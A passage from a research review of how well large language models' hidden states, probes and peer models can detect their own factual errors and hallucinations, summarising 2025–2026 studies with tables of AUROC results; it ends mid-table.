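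Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be self-consistent, the kind that is hardest to detect. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the strongest current models.

### Errors that use the same recall as facts

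*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the processing behind errors and facts. It distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An associated hallucination draws on a real association with the person named. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. An unassociated hallucination has no strong connection with the name, as when a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston writes that she was born in Portland.

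Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To classify the errors, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

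Earlier research had divided factual recall into three stages. The early layers build up information about the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers then carries it to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each stage in turn. Associated hallucinations and correct answers depended on the stages in similar ways, while unassociated hallucinations depended on them much less.

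The similarity in attention is partly built into the comparison, because Cheang and colleagues had used attention to define the categories. Their other measurements are more independent:

- The hidden states for the person's name were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. For unassociated ones, they were up to 5% smaller in the middle layers.
- At layer 25, the last-token hidden states of different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, and so did those of associated hallucinations. Unassociated hallucinations were more alike, at about 0.5.
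- A standard measure of how cleanly two groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations and correct answers. For associated hallucinations and correct answers it was 0.002.

The mix of errors also varies with how well known the person is. For the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 34% and 14%. Associated hallucinations therefore made up nearly 30% of the errors about the most-viewed people, whom users probably ask about most often.

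The next table shows how well different signals separated each kind of hallucination from correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
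| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The person's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, detected Llama's unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the probes did, without using the model's internal states. For associated hallucinations, the best probe was better than chance but too weak to be very useful. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe for Llama caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 87% and 8% for unassociated hallucinations.

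Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse, which changes its weights. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated ones, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

These results support the claim in the paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, but they don't show that internal states contain nothing about truth. Each probe had only 2,000 training examples, and the questions covered four facts about people, so a better detector might find more. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied were also easier for probes to detect, but they aren't the same as associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on the subject's name but which the model doesn't necessarily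 repeat every time.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model trained to predict its own accuracy might learn to predict its consistency instead, if consistency is easier to detect than truth. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this on ten open-weight models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They report sizes of 3 to 9 billion parameters, but one, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion.

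The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. The five dataset variants were MMLU-Pro with four or ten options, the medical exam set MedMCQA with four, and generated arithmetic problems with four or ten. Yax and colleagues held out whole topics for testing: computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro, ophthalmology, physiology and skin for MedMCQA, and multiplication by a one-digit number for arithmetic. The arithmetic topic is much closer to its training topics, such as multiplication by larger numbers, than the other held-out topics are to theirs.

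Accuracy on a question here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how far the probability is concentrated on one option, whichever it is:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. H is then 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88. The table compares this case with two less confident ones.

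| Probabilities of the four options | Consistency | Accuracy if the favourite is right | Accuracy if the favourite is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 (no favourite) | 0.25 (no favourite) |

Consistency is high when accuracy is close to 1 and also when it is close to 0. A score that tracks consistency therefore forms a U when plotted against accuracy, with consistently wrong answers on the left.

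Yax and colleagues added small trainable adapters to each model and a linear probe on the output of the last layer. They trained both to predict the original model's accuracy from only the question and its options. The adapters change the hidden states that the probe uses, so this is not a probe on a frozen model, and neither is Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). The adapted network can also no longer answer questions.

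Before training, the models' written percentages for their chance of being right had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from the switch from written percentages to a probe.

Whether the trained score tracked consistency or accuracy more closely depended on the questions. On MedMCQA, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They formed the U shape, with high scores for many questions that the model reliably got wrong. No prediction fell below 25%, the accuracy of a model with no preference among four options. On four-option arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

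Yax and colleagues tried every trained model on all five test sets to test whether the similarity of the questions explained this. They subtracted the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy, so a positive number means the score correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with the probe halfway through the network.

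| Trained on | Tested on | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five test sets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Scores trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on other subjects. The same pattern appeared among individual questions. Yax and colleagues used a separate text encoder to measure the average distance from each of the 38,581 test questions to its 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the score tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

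On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the scores also came to follow consistency early in training, on both training and test questions. With more training, they came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but they didn't follow accuracy any better on the test topics.

A probe on the last layer might pick up consistency from the answer itself, because that layer's output directly determines the probabilities of the options. The middle probe tests this by reading the network halfway through, before the model has computed those probabilities. Its average correlation with accuracy was 0.55, down from 0.73 at the last layer, but its scores still followed consistency on general and medical questions. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared, so it probably depends on later layers.

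Yax and colleagues trained new adapters for the middle probe, so the first half of the network may have learned to estimate consistency only through that training. The semantic entropy probes are better evidence about frozen models, and they also worked before the model began to answer.

On unfamiliar questions, the scores follow consistency more closely than accuracy, but they may also contain other information. If the MedMCQA predictions tracked accuracy only through consistency, consistency itself should have a correlation with accuracy of about 0.86 (0.81/0.94). Comparing the predictions' correlations with accuracy and with consistency doesn't test this. A better test would check whether the score still separates right answers from wrong ones among questions with equal consistency.

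### What hidden states add to consistency

If hidden states mostly record consistency, they should add little to a detector that already measures it. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested something similar in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They trained a detector on the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers, then measured how much adding hidden states improved it. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks.

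When the models had to write catalogue codes for attack methods and software weaknesses, adding hidden states to the detector raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, since the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, and Llama's gain was still 0.039 when the detector without hidden states also had the full text of the response. All these gains were statistically significant. So most, but not all, of the useful information was available outside the hidden states. Since the detector without hidden states used much more than consistency, this test can't isolate how much of the overlap was due to consistency alone.

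*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cases where a probe seems to reveal more knowledge than the model's answers do. Most of the gap was already present in the margin between the model's output scores, and moving the decision threshold could largely close it without access to the hidden states.

### Whether confident errors can be detected from inside

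Yax and colleagues give a general argument for why consistency is the signal that carries over. A model has direct access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth. Because its training text contains falsehoods, some of its false beliefs may be as firm as its true ones and look the same in its hidden states. Errors that a model makes very consistently may therefore be undetectable from those states.

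Nothing in a forward pass compares an answer with the world, so it is hard to dispute that a model lacks direct access to the truth. But self-consistent errors would be undetectable only if true and false beliefs held equally firmly also looked alike in every other respect. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that they do not look entirely alike. Their probes separated self-consistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 even on a dataset the probes had not been trained on. The argument is therefore better at explaining why such errors are hard to detect than at supporting the claim that they are undetectable.

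One reason for the difference may be that a model can contain conflicting information. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes errors in which the model lacks the fact, has learned something false, or has the right association but the context favours a competing one. In the last case, the network contains information that contradicts its answer. This may be an example of what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge, where a probe ranked the right answer above the one the model preferred. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a related case, in which a probe could detect that a chain of steps was running on corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence did not reflect this. When a model has simply learned a falsehood, there may be no such conflict to detect.

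Contradictions can also show up in a model's judgments. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and software can detect this without knowing which claim is true. But a model that accepts the second and rejects the first is wrong without contradicting itself, an error Gorbett and colleagues call a flip.

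One study of 15 models and five datasets examined false claims that two models both accepted. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, it found that contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of these shared errors in the models' outputs, and 5% to 77% in probes on their hidden states. The remaining errors were flips, in which the model or probe accepted the false claim and rejected the true one paired with it. Training a probe on both claims in each pair tends to make its judgments coherent, which removes the contradictions but can leave the errors in place. A lack of contradictions is therefore weak evidence that a detector is right.

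Another reply to Yax and colleagues is that a detector can learn where a model's firm beliefs tend to be false. For example, given enough answers about eye diseases marked right or wrong, it can learn to rate the model's answers on that subject as less reliable. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer learning from the model's track record. The reply works for questions similar to the marked ones, but it also partly supports their point, because the marks supply information about the world that the model's own beliefs lack.

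General knowledge of a subject does not easily explain the arithmetic result, because the test questions were all of one type and the scores for Qwen3.5-9B still followed accuracy almost perfectly from question to question. The size of the numbers may have indicated how hard each question was. The adapters might also have learned to do some of the multiplication, in which case the trained network was using a new ability to check the original model's answers.

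Yax and colleagues also suggest that no finite system can fully represent the limits of its own knowledge, just as a map can't contain a complete drawing of itself. But a model doesn't need perfect self-knowledge to refuse usefully. A short rule such as "often wrong about eye diseases" takes little capacity and could prevent many errors.

A second model can supply information that the first lacks. Tan and colleagues gave each question and answer to another model and combined a probe on its hidden states with the original probe. On self-consistent errors in familiar datasets, AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

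Choosing a second model from another developer may matter less than this suggests. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with one type of probe, errors were less correlated between model families than within them (0.26 against 0.36), but pairs from different families accepted the same false claims almost as often as pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%). The second model's accuracy had a larger effect. Tan and colleagues compared second models for checking Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Those with 3 billion parameters raised AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879.

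## Whether a model's own states tell more than an outside observer can learn

A detector that reads a model's hidden states may be using information that exists only in that model, such as whether it recalled a fact. Or it may be detecting that the question is hard, which another model could detect too. Researchers use the term privileged access for information about a model's state that an outside observer could not obtain. To look for it, they train two predictors of the model's errors, one using the model itself and one using a different model, and compare their scores.

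Comparing the target with another language model of the same size is a harder test than the earlier comparisons with text classifiers. Unlike the small encoder that Seo and colleagues used, the other model was trained on much the same text as the target, so it can identify which facts are obscure.

### Models that predict each other's errors

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors with 3 to 72 billion parameters from five model families. In the main experiment, target language models answered MMLU questions in their own words, and a judge model with the answer key graded the answers. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each predictor on about 10,000 of the graded answers to output "yes" or "no" for whether the target had answered, or would answer, correctly. The predictor's probability of "yes" was its score.

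Fine-tuning added a small set of extra weights, so these predictors are not probes on frozen models. But a model trained to predict itself still starts with the knowledge and internal processing that produced its answers. If it has private information about its own success, this training should help reveal that information.

The table gives AUROC for the two largest models. The predictor received either the question alone or the question and the target's answer.

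| Target | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. When the answer is visible, subject knowledge explains the difference. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen detects wrong answers more often.

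The version without answers is the better test of self-knowledge. Qwen predicted better than Llama by 0.031 when the target was Qwen and by 0.006 when it was Llama. Averaging each model's lead in predicting itself (0.031 for Qwen and −0.006 for Llama) cancels out Qwen's general superiority and leaves a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B. Differences this small could easily be chance. When the predictors also saw the answers, the self-prediction advantage was slightly negative for the two pairs with published scores, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own wrong answers too highly.

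Fine-tuning might have hidden a private signal, so Xiao and colleagues also had five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters judge their own and each other's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84, and its lowest score was on its own answers.

### What a record of past answers adds

If a model has no advantage in predicting whether its own answers are correct, one predictor can serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and called the result a generalized correctness model. Its average AUROC on MMLU was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for eight predictors each trained on one model's answers. On Qwen3-8B's own answers it scored 0.867, while a Qwen3-8B trained only on those answers scored 0.835.

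The generalized predictor also worked on models outside its training data. It reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini and 0.877 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for the single-model predictors trained on them. Part of its advantage may come from training on eight times as many marked answers as each single-model predictor.

Most of what the predictor learned was not specific to any model. In a version given the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, still above the single-model predictor's 0.810. A predictor can therefore gain a lot from learning which questions are hard and which answers are plausible, even without being told which model answered.

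A record of one model's past answers can help a second model predict the first one's errors without training, if the second model is capable enough. When Qwen3-32B saw five similar past questions with Gemma 3 27B's marked answers, its AUROC for predicting Gemma's errors rose from 0.725 to 0.796, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got slightly worse.

Moving to a new dataset affected calibration more than ranking. The generalized predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Recalibrating the MMLU-trained predictor on 5% of the TriviaQA answers reduced its error to 0.031.

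Other experiments suggest that models read their own records much as an outsider would. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, and their predictions correlated with what they actually did at 0.19 on average. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers showed each of 26 models that interpret images another model's record, presented as its own. For every 10 points of difference between the two records, the model's forecast of its own accuracy moved 5.4 points towards the false record.

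### How agreement can hide a private signal

A model's internal states may still contain private information about whether its answer is correct, even when an outside observer predicts this equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

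An invented example with 100 factual questions shows why this matters. "Peer" here means another model of similar size.

| | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Peer right | 50 | 10 |
| Peer wrong | 10 | 30 |

Suppose an observer knows only whether the peer was right and predicts the same result for the target. The observer is correct on 80 of the 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79, despite having no information about the target. On the 20 questions where the models differ, the observer is always wrong, and the AUROC is 0.

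A probe on the peer's hidden states can succeed in the same way. If those states show whether the peer recalls a fact, the probe can use this to predict whether the target recalls it too. The comparison could therefore show a tie even if both models have private signals.

Stronger models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

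### The disagreement test

Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a frozen target model would answer correctly. They trained separate probes for each of three targets: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The self-probe used the target's own hidden states. External probes used the states of the other two models or of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison and doesn't answer questions. All the probes used states at the last token of the question, taken at every fifth layer.

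The datasets TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka tested factual recall, while MATH and GSM1K tested mathematics. The models received no documents, so even HotpotQA depended on memory.

On the full test sets, the self-probes had no clear advantage. Gemma's self-probe led by about 0.02 on factual questions, but Gemma's states were usually also the best external predictor of the other two models, so its lead may come from representing the questions better. The other two models' self-probes had no reliable lead on factual questions, and none of the three had one in mathematics.

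Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the target was right and the peer wrong, or the reverse. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because the target succeeds on them exactly when the peer fails. A probe retrained on the peer's states could learn to detect the peer's success and predict the opposite for the target, so it could score well using only information about the peer.

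The table shows how much higher the self-probe's AUROC was than the best external probe's on these questions. The first number is the average over layers, and the second is for the best layer. The figures come from an extended version of the experiment that added Qwen3-32B as both a target and an observer.

| Target | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.034 / 0.081 | 0.025 / 0.035 | 0.023 / 0.056 | −0.010 / 0.005 |
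| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 / 0.030 | 0.020 / 0.042 | 0.032 / 0.065 | −0.011 / −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.015 / 0.031 | 0.016 / 0.033 | −0.004 / 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.022 / 0.012 | 0.015 / 0.045 | 0.000 / 0.005 | −0.009 / 0.001 |

In the original experiment with three models, the self-probe's lead was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. With Qwen3-32B as an extra observer, the lead averaged across layers remained significant in seven of the nine. More flexible probes, built from small neural networks, gave similar results.

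Ashuach and colleagues summarise the lead on facts as about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is the share of the external probe's shortfall from a perfect score that the self-probe makes up:

share = (self − external) / (1 − external)

If the external probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the share is 5%. The published leads and shares imply that the self-probes averaged only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions. Even at the best layer, they stayed below 0.60. The private signal is therefore real but weak. When two similar models disagree about a fact, the target's states before it answers give little indication of which model is right.

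The self-probes had no advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, the external probes for the three original targets were ahead by 0.09 to 0.15 at the best layer, but each pair of those models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions, so these figures are imprecise. On MATH, where each pair disagreed on more than 2,500 problems, the self-probes still had no lead. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a maths problem depends mainly on its structure, which any capable model can read from the question.

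### Whether recall explains the lead

The lead appears at a depth that fits an explanation based on memory. The self-probe had no advantage on factual questions in the early layers, which mostly process wording. A reliable lead emerged around layers 10 to 15, a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew in later layers. In the recall process that Cheang and colleagues studied, the middle layers carry information about the subject to the end of the prompt, so a difference between what two models remember should show up at about this depth.

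Another experiment replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, starting with a phrase such as "This text discusses". The target model read this sentence, and a probe on its states predicted whether the model would answer the original question correctly. The probe kept 54% of its above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Much of the signal on factual questions therefore depends on how familiar the model is with the things mentioned. Some of that familiarity is shared by all models, as with famous people, and some depends on what a particular model retained from training.

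The disputed questions might also differ from the rest in ways that favour self-probes. They are probably harder than average, and a self-probe might cope better with unusual questions. Ashuach and colleagues reply that a general change in difficulty should harm both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes were harmed much more.

That reply is incomplete. External probes should lose more on these questions anyway, because any trace of the peer's own success is now misleading, as in the example above. The results on MATH are a better defence. Selecting disputed problems there gave self-probes no advantage, so the selection doesn't create one by itself.

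Because of the same effect, the lead on disputed questions probably overstates how much the target's private signal adds. Part of the lead comes from useful information in the target's states, and part from misleading information in the peer's. Both parts are evidence that models contain signals of their own, but only the first would help a detector.

### Two answers to the same question

The disagreement test uses probes that read only the question. Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, is another way to rule out question difficulty as an explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) makes this comparison with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. On a synthetic logic task, a probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Given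 one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, the probe scored the successful one higher 74% of the time.

So the probe detected more than difficulty. But a fine-tuned language model that read only the text of the same tokens did about as well, which suggests that the text of the reasoning already showed how the attempt was going. The result comes from one model and one task, and a similar test on school maths problems was inconclusive.

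Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asks whether signals of correctness in a model's hidden states follow the truth or the model's own judgement of its answer. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths and film questions and then judged whether each answer was correct. Lu recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer, before asking for the judgement, and looked at cases where the judgement was wrong.

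In all eight comparisons, a direction fitted to separate right from wrong answers in one subject tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected when applied to the other subject. The part of the signal that carried over between subjects therefore followed the model's own judgement more than the truth. This supports the idea that detectors pick up a kind of self-assessment. It doesn't show that the assessment is private, because Lu did not test whether another model's states could predict it, and a second model might endorse the same wrong answers.

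### Observers that know something else

As in Tan and colleagues' experiments, a second model can also contribute knowledge that the target lacks. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first one's answer and measure how improbable it finds each of the T tokens:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

Here p is the probability that the second model assigns to a token of the answer. In one example, Llama 3 8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, but the correct year is 1941. The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned a low probability to the token 1942, so the answer got a high surprise score.

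Using a second model's surprise to predict the answering model's errors requires no training or labeled answers. On MMLU, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the answering model's own probabilities. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo 7B's answers, the method scored 0.90 and entropy scored 0.50. Results on TriviaQA were mixed, and some models' own probabilities predicted their errors better than the second model's surprise did.

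The advantage depends on the two models making different mistakes. Reading hidden states instead of printed answers doesn't make those mistakes more independent. In tests on 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.28 using probes and 0.25 using the models' outputs.

### Checking claims against a source

Observer models do especially well when the task is to check a text against a source. *Grounding Probes* describes a detector for unsupported statements in RAGTruth. A frozen observer model reads the source, the question and the finished response, and a linear probe takes the observer's hidden states, averaged over the response, as input.

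Observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters achieved AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The same probe worked on responses from six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not available to outsiders. Leaving one of the six out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had already built a similar detector in *A Single Direction of Truth*, for news summaries and for short stories that end in a contradiction.

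These results don't show that an observer can learn what another model remembers. Suppose the source gives a restaurant's closing time as 8 p.m. and the response gives 9 p.m. The observer has both texts and can find the error without knowing anything about the model. But when a model answers from memory, the evidence of whether it knows the fact is partly in its weights. Seo and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe hallucination with a source text as more a matter of grounding than of self-assessment.

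Two results in *Grounding Probes* fit this distinction. At the last token before the response, the observer's states gave an AUROC of only about 0.52, so the detector depended almost entirely on reading the response. Probes trained to predict whether answers from memory were correct scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, despite having far more training data. Those probes also differed in other settings, which may account for some of the gap.

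*Grounding Probes* includes no comparison with the hidden states of the model that wrote each response. Those states might add information, such as whether the model was copying from the source or relying on memory, but a detector can do well at this task without them.

### How large the private signal is

For factual questions, the disagreement test gives the best estimate of what the model's own states add before it has answered. On the one-fifth of questions where similar models disagree, using those states gives an AUROC about 0.02 higher on average than an outside observer achieves, and up to 0.08 higher at the best layer. Over all questions, the layer-averaged advantage was close to zero, ranging from −0.014 to 0.021. In mathematics, there is no evidence so far that the model's states contain information an outside observer can't get. Checking claims against a source doesn't require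 such information.

There is less evidence for detectors that read the model's states while it writes an answer, as BEATRICE and Gnosis do. A fair test would compare those states with the states of a second model reading the same answer. The closest test is the transfer of Gnosis between models in the same family, where access to the target model's own states added at most 0.03. Ghasemabadi and Niu acknowledge that Gnosis does not transfer reliably to unrelated models, so the difference could be larger between families.

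Studies disagree on whether models are better than other models at predicting or explaining their own behaviour in general. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. When both trained on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in all five model families tested, models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behaviour better than other models' explanations did. One possible reason, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, is that models predict similar models best, and a model is most similar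 to itself.

A private signal that adds only a few hundredths to a detector's score can't account for scores of 0.8 or 0.9. Another capable model could provide most of the information that question-based probes use, once it has learned from the target's marked answers. Using the target's own states still takes less computation, because the target has already produced them, whereas an observer has to process the text again.

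## Whether the model itself has access to its confidence

A probe can predict a model's errors from a pattern in its hidden states even if that pattern has no effect on what the model does next, including whether it answers or refuses. An accurate probe is therefore not enough to show that the model has access to its confidence. Researchers also have to change the internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. It is harder to establish whether the model can report that state, because a model can learn to sound unsure from human writing.

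### Confidence and the decision to refuse

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment using factual questions from SimpleQA, which they rewrote as four-option multiple choice.

In phase 1 the models had to answer every question, and GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability GPT-4o gave its chosen option and calibrated that probability by temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The best constant was 4.1, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme.

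Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o refused 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. GPT-4o's phase 1 confidence predicted these refusals much better than did the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or refuse.

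Confidence still left most of the variation in refusals unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. The refusals also did not target wrong answers well. GPT-4o gave 63% fewer wrong answers than in phase 1, but also 53% fewer right ones.

Phase 3 tested causation by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. This requires access to the model's internals, so Kumaran and colleagues used the open model Gemma 3 27B. For questions it had answered correctly in phase 2, they calculated a margin:

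margin = highest probability among the four answers − probability of refusing

They averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt for 25 high-margin questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-margin ones. They scaled the resulting vector to 3% of the usual size of a hidden state, then added or subtracted up to twice that vector at one layer while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

Without steering, Gemma refused 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Both figures with steering are averages over separate runs at layers 30 to 40.

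The direction clearly affects refusal, but it may not represent confidence alone. The margin includes the probability of refusing, so the direction partly measures how close the model is to refusing. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from refusing to answering, and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to refusal. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so the 67% comes close to restating the result. A direction taken from phase 1, where the model could not refuse, would be a cleaner test of whether confidence affects refusal.

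Like the gain setting in the daimon wrapper, steering changes coverage more than it improves the choice of which questions to refuse. Moving from the most confident setting to the least confident one raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 53.7% to 59.2%. Out of every 100 questions, this change removed about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones.

In phase 4, the prompt told GPT-4o to refuse if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o refused more often as the threshold rose, but its phase 1 confidence still affected how often it refused about as much as the threshold did. It was also far more cautious than the instruction required, refusing about half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%.

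Similar patterns appeared in Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, but depended on the prompt. With GPT-4o's phase 4 prompt, Gemma refused fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used one that made Gemma refuse every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it refused only 4% of questions in phase 2. The evidence therefore shows that confidence can drive refusals once a prompt produces them, but not that models generally refuse when unsure.

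Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma's hidden states contained a better signal of correctness that its refusals didn't use. A linear probe on the hidden states just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the model's calibrated confidence. In this test, at least, Gemma's refusals followed its confidence, and the remaining information about correctness didn't predict them once the researchers accounted for that confidence.

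### What spoken confidence tracks

Many applications ask a model how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether the reply measures the chance of being right or the model's willingness to stand by its answer. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence, either in words or as a number from 0 to 100. Later, a new prompt showed the model its answer and asked it to choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The earlier question and rating prompts didn't mention this choice.

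Kumaran compared how well each measure of confidence predicted the two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

The table gives the ranges for four models without extended reasoning on two question sets.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Gap |
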